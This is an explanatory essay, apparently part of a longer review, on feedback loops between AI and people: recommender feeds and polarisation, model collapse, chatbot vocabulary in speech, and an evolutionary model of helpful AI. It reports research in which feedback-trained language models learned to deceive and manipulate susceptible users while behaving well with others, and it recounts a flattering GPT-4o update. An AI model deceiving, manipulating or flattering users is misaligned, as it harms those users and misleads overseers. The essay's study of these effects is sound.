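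Audits of YouTube itself also suggest that people's own choices play a large role in what they watch. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of one such audit, as saying that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. People often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. But an earlier recommendation may have led to a subscription, so subscribing doesn't prove that the preference formed without the recommender's influence.

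Researchers studying TikTok have mostly used accounts that they control. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave some accounts an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, and cooking videos came to dominate their feeds. Apart from two phases of exploration, only 10 to 20 per cent of the videos fell outside an account's interests. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that users may struggle to get rid of content they no longer want, partly because TikTok buries its most effective control, "Not Interested", in the interface. These audits show how the feed responds to behaviour, but they can't show whether it changes people's preferences, because the accounts have no preferences of their own.

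### Feeds during and after the 2020 election

The largest experiments on real feeds took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for thousands of users. They used the platforms less and saw different political content, but surveys over the following three months showed no significant change in their political attitudes or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. Other experiments in the series removed reshared posts, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on polarisation.

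Twitter's ranking affected how people felt as they read. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users over about two weeks in February 2023. One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

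The political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. The ranking also selected tweets with more hostility towards opponents, by 0.24, and reading its selections left people feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, people rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but that extra time did not prove that they were satisfied, at least with the political tweets.

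Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions might fade within minutes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a longer exposure on 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days of normal use, it moved these posts down some users' feeds for a week and added more of them to other users' feeds.

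*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that seeing fewer hostile posts raised participants' ratings of the opposing party by an average of 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), while seeing more lowered them by an average of 2.5 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the researchers had tested people with very political feeds at the most heated stage of an election, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

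### When switching off doesn't undo switching on

All the users in Meta's chronological-feed experiment had already used the ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that this might explain the null result. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

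Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people more conservative on an index of policy views and opinions about current events. The change was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

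The ranked feed showed people more conservative posts and more political activists, which led some users to follow conservative activists. Their list of followed accounts is a small-scale ecological inheritance because they kept following these activists afterwards. Even a purely chronological feed would now show them 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it would show people who had never switched.

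This explanation depends partly on comparing different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could matter. The results also come from one platform under one owner, and Republicans and independents account for most of the shift.

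### Longer tests and wider effects

People who doubt the null results usually say that the experiments were too short, covered one platform at a time, and left everyone else's posts unchanged. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first two objections. The study used a browser extension to give 9,386 American adults either one of five alternative rankings of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or their usual feeds, for up to six months around the 2024 election.

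Averaged over the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on the same 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's typical growth in the United States of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Their broader index of polarisation improved by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

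Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment on three platforms produced an effect about as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week on X. If the influence of feeds accumulated, the longer experiment should have found a larger effect, though the two studies changed feeds in different ways. Stray and colleagues also couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place, and participants might have changed more if the phone apps had used the new rankings.

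The complaint about other people's posts applies however long the experiments run and however many platforms they cover. A participant gets a new feed, but friends, journalists and politicians keep writing for the old one. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, writers who had learned that angry posts reach more people might start to write differently. Users would also respond to one another. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports experiments in which people became more extreme and more hostile to opponents after talking in like-minded groups, and less hostile after talking in mixed groups.

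*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing such a loop. In its controlled experiment, combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement increased the consumption of ideologically extreme content and the political division of the audience. However, an audience can divide because each side reads different things, without anyone's opinions changing. A fuller test would give whole communities different rankings for long enough that their writers adjusted too. None of the field experiments described here did that, so they can't rule out large effects of this kind.

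### Ranking by what people say they want, or by what both sides approve

If engagement is a poor proxy, a platform could rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each participant had judged and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The new selection contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking and made readers happier.

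It also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. Favoring the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted reduced the attacks without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. But nobody used either version as a daily feed, and the 20 tweets to choose from may have included few polite ones from opponents.

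Ranking by cross-group approval favours posts that people on both sides would value. Stray and colleagues tested one version, Diverse Approval, along with four other rankings.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
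| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates for Diverse Approval pointed towards less polarisation, so the results are inconclusive rather than a clear failure. Diverse Approval used a language model to guess what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and using real votes from both sides might have led to a better selection of posts.

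The two rankings with significant effects count as adaptive corrections if the standard is hostility between parties. Add News looks worse if the standard is endorsement, because its users reported poorer experiences on the platforms. Challenging Stereotypes had a similar effect on its users' experience. The ranking that demoted toxic posts had no significant effect on reported experience. This makes it the most promising of the five, although its benefit was small.

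The firms might lose little by adopting such rankings. On average, the five rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. One of them, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced use on X. The average increase on X is also evidence against the idea that X's ranking had learned to change people so that they would use X as much as possible, since academics with a browser extension got people to use it slightly more. But X may have been aiming for something other than time, such as advertising revenue.

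### Which claims the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that feeds change behaviour. Random changes to a feed have altered how long people stay, what they see and whom they follow, and the change in whom they follow can outlast the feed that caused it.

Some evidence, mostly from politics, suggests that feeds change what people think and want. X's ranking shifted opinions on policy and current events, and hostile posts slightly worsened feelings about the other party. These findings concern political attitudes, but a recommender learns mainly from tastes in content, such as whether someone would rather read about crime or cooking. Google's ad study is better evidence about what people will click on, but people who learn to ignore bad ads may be changing their expectations more than their tastes.

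The third claim, that training drives recommenders to change people because doing so increases their reward, is supported only by simulations designed so that it would. None of the experiments on real feeds tested whether people became easier to predict, which is the central step in Russell's argument. The results on X can also be explained without the claim. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the ranked feed had several times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological one, so a system that merely chose popular posts could have shifted opinions as a side effect. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so it isn't clear that making users more hostile would increase a recommender's reward.

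A platform could test the third claim directly by training one recommender to maximize immediate clicks and another to maximize use over months. It could randomly assign users to each, then later offer both groups the same unfamiliar items. If the long-term recommender's users had changed their tastes more, and in a direction that made their choices easier to predict, that would be the first good evidence from real users that Russell is right.

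## Language models that learn from text and approval they have influenced

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among things people have made, a language model writes new text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can influence later training in two ways. People publish what models write, and engineers may then collect it as training data. People also rate a chatbot's replies, and engineers train the chatbot to earn better ratings, and the chatbot may have influenced what those people consider a good reply.

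Training on text written by earlier models could make later models worse without changing any reader's mind, and training on approval could change what users want even if engineers removed every machine-written sentence from the training data. Because either effect could occur without the other, each needs its own evidence and perhaps its own remedy.

### How models forget rare cases

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. They call the result model collapse. The models first lose information about rare cases, and may eventually produce output quite unlike the original data, often with much less variety.

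Sampling alone can make a rare word disappear from the text that models learn from. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains a regional word for a bread roll, and the first model has learned this frequency exactly. Engineers train the second model on 1,000 passages written by the first. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the second model never learns the word and can't pass it on. If the word survives, it can still disappear in the next round.

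| Rounds of sampling | Chance that the word has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

In a few runs the word becomes more common instead, and its average frequency over all possible runs stays at one in a thousand. But a lost word can't return, so variety keeps falling. Genetic drift can remove a harmless gene from a small population in the same way.

The loss also appears in the variance, the usual measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. If each generation consists of *M* cases drawn at random from the previous generation, the expected variance after *t* generations is

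Vₜ = V₀(1 − 1/M)ᵗ.

With 100 cases, half of the variance has gone after about 69 generations. With 1,000 cases, that takes about 693.

Real models add errors of their own, because they may be too simple for the data or training may miss the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on its predecessor's text. Later models wrote more and more passages that the first model would have been likely to produce, along with a few strange ones it would never have produced. When they kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round's training data, performance fell only slightly.

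### Keeping the original text

Developers usually keep their old data when they collect more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories from the original set kept rising when each model's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that a series of models can preserve its starting data, whether or not people wrote it.

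A simple linear model explains the difference. If one round of fitting adds a squared error of 1, replacing the old data with new data adds another 1 every round. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is 1/*i* of the total in round *i* and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. These additions shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but generating a larger synthetic dataset each time, which adds 1/*i* in round *i*.

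| Method | Error after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace them with a growing synthetic dataset | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep everything | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

A larger synthetic dataset slows the growth in error, but the growth stops only if the old data is kept. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even though the old data was kept, and the generated faces lost features such as glasses.

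Researchers disagree about whether results like these count as collapse. In the 2025 paper *Position*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in research on the subject. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most severe predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the threat to rare cases is real.

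An error that stops growing can still be costly. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A company could therefore spend heavily on more data without improving its models, even if they never got worse.

The size of each new dataset matters too. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data it takes to prevent collapse. In the variance formula above, if the first dataset has 100 cases and each later one is twice as large as the last, about 98 per cent of the variance remains, however many datasets follow. Training sets have grown quickly. Those for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15 trillion in three versions.

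Other recent work examines how the source of training data affects model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. A model trained entirely on another's output can avoid collapse if the other model learns only from stable sources. According to Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*, physicists showed in May 2026 that a single real data point prevented collapse in a class of simple statistical models, however much synthetic data surrounded it. Avoiding collapse is a low standard, though, because one real example can keep a model's output from narrowing to a single value without giving the model any information about a particular subject.

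*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that synthetic data can also improve a model if engineers select it well. But it adds that filtering is difficult because nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given example.

### The web as an inherited environment

That uncertainty now affects a large part of the web. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. They ran two AI detectors on the pages and corrected for errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

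The figure includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, so it overstates how much of the web models wrote by themselves. The growth came mostly from obscure sites. Text that a model wrote or revised appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, compared with 11.6 per cent from the most connected. If local words and unusual facts appear mainly on obscure sites, this text is spreading fastest where rare material is easiest to lose.

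For later models, these pages are an ecological inheritance, much like the soil that earthworms leave behind. But engineers can choose to train on an archive from before 2022, and earthworms have no such choice of soil. The archive preserves the regional word but contains nothing about later events. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that models may need fresh real data in every round.

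People pass on language through a similar chain, since children learn from what earlier learners say, and human languages have stayed usable. A 2024 letter in *Nature* was titled *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. In experiments where people pass an artificial language from learner to learner, the language tends to become simpler, and it keeps enough distinctions to be useful only if the learners also have to communicate with it.

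Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for the same effect in two language models over ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the best 70 per cent of passages sustained it, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not. They judged each passage by whether another model could answer questions from it and summarise it faithfully, and by whether it contained contradictions.

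The judge was a model standing in for a human reader, so the experiment doesn't show that human readers would choose the same passages. It does suggest that a language stays healthy because it is tested in every generation to see whether it works. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives another reason to think collapse isn't inevitable. In its mathematical model, successive learners trained on generated data can settle on well-structured data. However, the networks in that model are much simpler than a chatbot.

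### ChatGPT's words in human speech

Human writing and speech can keep models grounded in the world only to the extent that people don't simply repeat model output. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people had adopted ChatGPT's vocabulary. They had several GPT models edit human-written text and noted which words became more common. "Delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" were near the top of the list.

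The researchers studied speech because a writer can paste in text containing "delve" without adopting the word. In a version of the study extended to April 2026, they transcribed podcasts and used software to remove scripted ones, which left about 737,000 hours of conversation. They compared each word they studied with other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses and whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the word's use diverged from the comparison after the release, that would suggest ChatGPT had changed how people talk.

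In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 30 per cent in business and education podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

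The experiment shows that a chatbot can affect someone's choice of words for at least a few minutes. The podcasts cover years, but their speakers use English and talk in public more than most people do. ChatGPT may also have slightly affected the comparison words. As more companies released chatbots, it became harder to tell which one had caused a change.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below the expected level, by 15 per cent in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent in a general sample. Journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also stopped using it so often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before.

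The fall in the use of "delve" after its rise did little good or harm, but it shows that people can reverse a model's influence once they recognise it. The people in the picture game mostly didn't recognise that influence, and an influence on how someone reasons might be harder to spot than a word.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. That may be too strong as an objection to the remedies for collapse, which need data that bring in information from outside the models. A scientist who says "delve" while describing a new experiment still supplies such information. The finding is more worrying for anyone who wants human text as a record of how people would speak or think without AI.

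### Training on approval

Ratings can also change before a model has influenced anyone's tastes, because people expect their choices to train it. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this lost them money, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. Many people would welcome this change in the training data.

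In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only about 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

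If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and a company checks 100 conversations at random, about two will involve a susceptible user, and there is a 13 per cent chance that none will. Average satisfaction would also look high, because the susceptible users approve of what the model tells them. The study shows that training can produce such targeting without anyone designing it, but its users were programs, so it doesn't show how many real people a chatbot could exploit in this way.

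### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the chatbot flatter nearly everyone in the same way. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the flattery worse.

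Besides pleasing test users, the update had done well on automated evaluations, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from complaints and internal monitoring that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The correction took roughly four days, compared with the 26 years between London's first cholera epidemic and the law that funded its sewers.

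Several things probably made the reversal so quick. The flattery was obvious within a single conversation, and users could compare the new version with the previous week's. Huge numbers of people encountered the fault at once and could post examples publicly. OpenAI still had the old model, so it could undo the change without devising a fix, and it needed no one else's permission. The absurd replies were also embarrassing the company, which gave it a reason to act even though the update had tested well.

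Few of these conditions would hold for the models that Williams and colleagues trained. Most users would see nothing wrong, and susceptible users might defend the chatbot. If the change were gradual, people would also have no recent version to compare it with. If users had come to expect more flattery over several years, they might even complain that a restored older model was cold.

The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly correct an obvious fault in training on approval. It is weaker evidence of what happens after the approval loop has changed people's standards, because those standards had little time to change in four days.

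### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible slower loop. Models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. Later models then learn from these users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this could make beliefs less diverse and might entrench false ones.

In one mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own evidence and from an AI adviser that learns from their estimates. A person who tells the adviser her estimate and later hears a version of it back may mistake it for new evidence and count it twice. If people and the adviser give each other's estimates enough weight, the whole group can become certain of a wrong answer. Simulations with language models gave similar results.

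Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They found that the variety of concepts in the conversations dropped after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage existing users to bring different tasks. A programmer who starts using a chatbot only for code will mention fewer concepts without having fewer beliefs. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to different chatbots for months and then ask for their opinions with no chatbot present.

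*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence of narrowing, from an experiment in which access to AI improved the ratings of people's short stories but made the stories more similar. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though readers as a group got less variety. The experiment measured only stories written with help, so it doesn't show whether the writers' own ideas had become more similar. Opinions could also diverge between groups, as in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation of chatbots with partisan audiences.

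Frigerio and colleagues examine another kind of lock-in, in which people become dependent on AI because they lose the skill to work without it. In their model, people copy whichever way of working seems more beneficial. The benefit of unaided work rises with a person's skill, which grows with practice and fades without it. AI-assisted work brings a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows as more people use AI and their work becomes less original.

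In one version, a fully skilled person gains 1 from unaided work, skill can fade to 0, and the penalty reaches 0.25 when everybody uses AI. If nobody uses AI yet, people start using it only if its benefit exceeds 1. Once everybody uses it, unaided work yields nothing, so people keep using AI until its benefit falls below 0.25. Between those values, the population can stay in either state, depending on its history. Some random switching narrows the range to between about 0.33 and 0.93.

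In this model, making AI output more varied so that stories are less alike can make the dependence harder to reverse, because it reduces the penalty that would otherwise push some people back to working without AI. The model is theoretical, and Frigerio and colleagues note that existing experiments haven't established whether short-term effects on skill turn into lasting losses.

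## Does the human record predict what AI systems will do?

The history of sewers and vaccines suggests a hopeful argument about AI:

1. People usually correct the harm that human niche construction causes.
2. AI feedback loops resemble human niche construction in the respects that led to correction.
3. Therefore, people will usually correct the harm that AI feedback loops cause.

Antibiotic resistance suggests a gloomier one:

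1. Many useful human practices have turned into traps, which go on doing harm because they are hard to leave.
2. AI feedback loops resemble those practices in the respects that made them hard to leave.
3. Therefore, AI feedback loops will tend to end in self-reinforcing proxy optima, where systems score well and miss their goals.

Nobody has counted how often human repair succeeds, so both first premises are uncertain. Laland and Brown, who come closest to defending the hopeful premise, acknowledge that people may not use a remedy because it costs too much or because they don't know what effects their activities have. In 2006 they also suggested that diet pills or other medication might eventually deal with people's excessive appetite for sugar and fat. In 2021 American regulators approved semaglutide, which reduces appetite, for weight loss. The drug came decades after obesity had become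 common, and many people who need it can't afford it.

Even an exact count wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose historians found that people had corrected 70 of 100 harmful practices, including 68 of the 80 whose harm was obvious but only 2 of the 20 whose harm was hard to see. For an AI system whose harm is hard to see, 10 per cent would be a better estimate of the chance of correction than 70 per cent. This is why both arguments depend on their second premise. Both could also be right, but about different systems.

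When people repaired the harm, they could usually see it without relying on the measure that had misled them. They responded before the damage became irreversible, and somebody had both the power and a motive to act. They also had alternatives to copy, such as the methods of a neighbouring farmer whose fields were doing better. These four conditions are an inference from a small number of histories, and people sometimes succeed without one of them. London's response to cholera, for example, was slow but worked.

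### Seeing the harm

AI companies have much better measurement tools than the yam farmers had. They log almost everything, can assign people at random to different versions of a product, and can survey them months later. Google's advertising team used such methods to find that poor ads were putting people off, which daily click counts had not shown. Outsiders can do some of this work too, as Stray and colleagues did with a browser extension.

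These instruments become less reliable when the evidence must come from people the system has already influenced. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* gives the hypothetical example of hospitals where AI marks up every scan. Junior radiologists learn from its markings, senior ones lose skills they no longer practise, and both catch fewer of its mistakes. The AI then learns from their confirmations.

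Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 scans and the radiologists catch 60. The hospital records those 60, and 40 patients get the wrong result. A few years later the AI still makes 100 errors in 10,000 scans, but the radiologists catch only 30. The AI seems to have improved because the hospital records half as many errors, but 70 patients now get the wrong result.

The hospital could still discover the problem, because tumours keep growing. If patients return a year later with cancers that the AI missed, their cases are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's confirmation. A news site has no evidence quite like this. Its owners could track readers' sleep or their estimates of local crime, but many other things affect both, and a reader who has come to enjoy crime stories won't report her new taste as a fault.

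### A response in time

A company can change a model in days, but people take months or years to develop new skills, laws and social norms. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* treats this difference in speed as a source of danger. Being able to change a model quickly also helps when the company decides to fix a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made its model flatter users.

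A toy model shows why the timing matters so much. Let *G* be the gap between how well a system scores and how well it serves its goal. Suppose that in every retraining cycle the gap grows by 10 per cent, and that correction removes a share *k* of the gap that existed when the cycle began:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(1 + 0.10 − k).

The gap shrinks by 5 per cent a cycle if *k* is 15 per cent, halving in about 14 cycles, but grows by 5 per cent a cycle if *k* is 5 per cent, doubling in about the same time. A modest difference in the effort put into correction therefore determines whether the gap shrinks or grows.

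Now suppose engineers retrain the system weekly, but nobody corrects it for some time. Once corrections begin, they remove 15 per cent a week.

| Delay before correction starts | Size of the gap by then, compared with the start | Further time needed to return to the starting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.5 times | About 7 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 3.5 times | About 24 weeks |
| 52 weeks | About 140 times | About 97 weeks |

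In the model, each week of delay adds nearly two weeks of repair, but the growth rate is made up, and real gaps level off. If a teenager spends ten minutes a day more on an app than she would like, that excess can't grow 140-fold, because it would then take up almost 24 hours a day. The model shows only that delay matters, and that it matters more when a system retrains often.

It also treats the gap as something engineers can remove by changing the software. Engineers can restore last month's model in a day or so, but that doesn't undo the changes in its users. For example, after researchers turned off the ranking in X's feed, users kept following the political activists it had led them to follow.

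### Power and motive

The operator of a large AI system has unusual power to repair it. Meta can change the feeds of billions of people with one decision, while a public health campaign against overprescribing has to persuade doctors to change their habits. But Meta has a weaker motive than such a campaign, since it may earn more from a feed that makes people anxious. Still, the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested hardly changed how long people used the platforms, so some repairs may cost the company little.

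In other cases no single company could repair the damage. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes an imaginary Friday evening in San Francisco, when three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI responds by overbooking, and prices rise in response to the false demand. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though each system has done what its owner asked. If only one company stopped making phantom bookings, it would get fewer tables for its customers, so the companies would have to stop together or somebody would have to make them stop.

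### Something to compare with

People can recognise a harmful practice more easily if others nearby do things differently. The public has few AI models and feeds to compare, but firms' own tests provide some variety. Because these tests assign users to versions at random, they are far more informative than a comparison between two villages. Firms usually end the test by giving everyone the winning version, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

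A firm could preserve variety by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version for years. Governments may also create some variety, since countries are now adopting different rules for the same platforms.

By these four tests, OpenAI's flattering update was much like the problems that people have repaired. A feed that gradually changed what its users wanted would be more like antibiotic resistance. So the second premise of the hopeful argument is plausible for sudden, obvious faults but doubtful for slow ones that alter people's judgement.

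### When selection favours AI that helps people

Helpful AI might also spread without anyone planning it, if people look after the systems that have helped them. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because their existence depended on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, worked out when natural selection would lead machines to treat us kindly.

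The model contains competing lineages, which are families of AI copies that share learned parameters and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy either provides a service to people, which uses up a fraction *c* of its resources, or uses all of them to produce more copies. Lineages differ in how often their copies help, and this tendency passes to the next cycle. A tendency that leads to more copies will become more common even if the copies don't want anything.

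Helping slows a lineage's growth, so it needs a compensating advantage, which in the model comes from shared failures. With probability *p* per cycle, a shock such as a flaw in the shared parameters hits every copy in the lineage, and the copies then need restoring. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help to helpful copies. The AI may also have some capacity to restore itself, and *a* is the ratio of that capacity to people's capacity to restore it.

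If people help only after failures, and *s* is above one half, selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful copies is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is what a lineage loses by helping when people restore unhelpful copies by mistake, and the third is the reduction that comes from the AI's ability to restore itself.

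With a shock in 2 per cent of cycles and a cost of 10 per cent, which are values that Lo and Zhao use, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (a) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 90% | 0 | 7.8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10.2% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, a lineage that never helped would grow fastest in ordinary cycles but disappear at the first shock. A lineage in which a fifth of the copies help gives up 2 per cent of its output in an ordinary cycle and always has some copies that people will restore.

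The table also shows that selection favours no helping at all if people's accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, even when the AI depends on them completely. The same is true once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, even when people's accuracy is perfect. Butler's argument therefore omits a condition, which is that people must favour the AI that helps them. If they looked after all AI equally, a lineage that made them richer would bear the burden of doing so and its competitors would share the benefit. Silver and Di Paolo's builders had a similar problem, but the gene for building spread because the benefits stayed close to the builders.

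People can do better by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary cycles. If the expected extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps.

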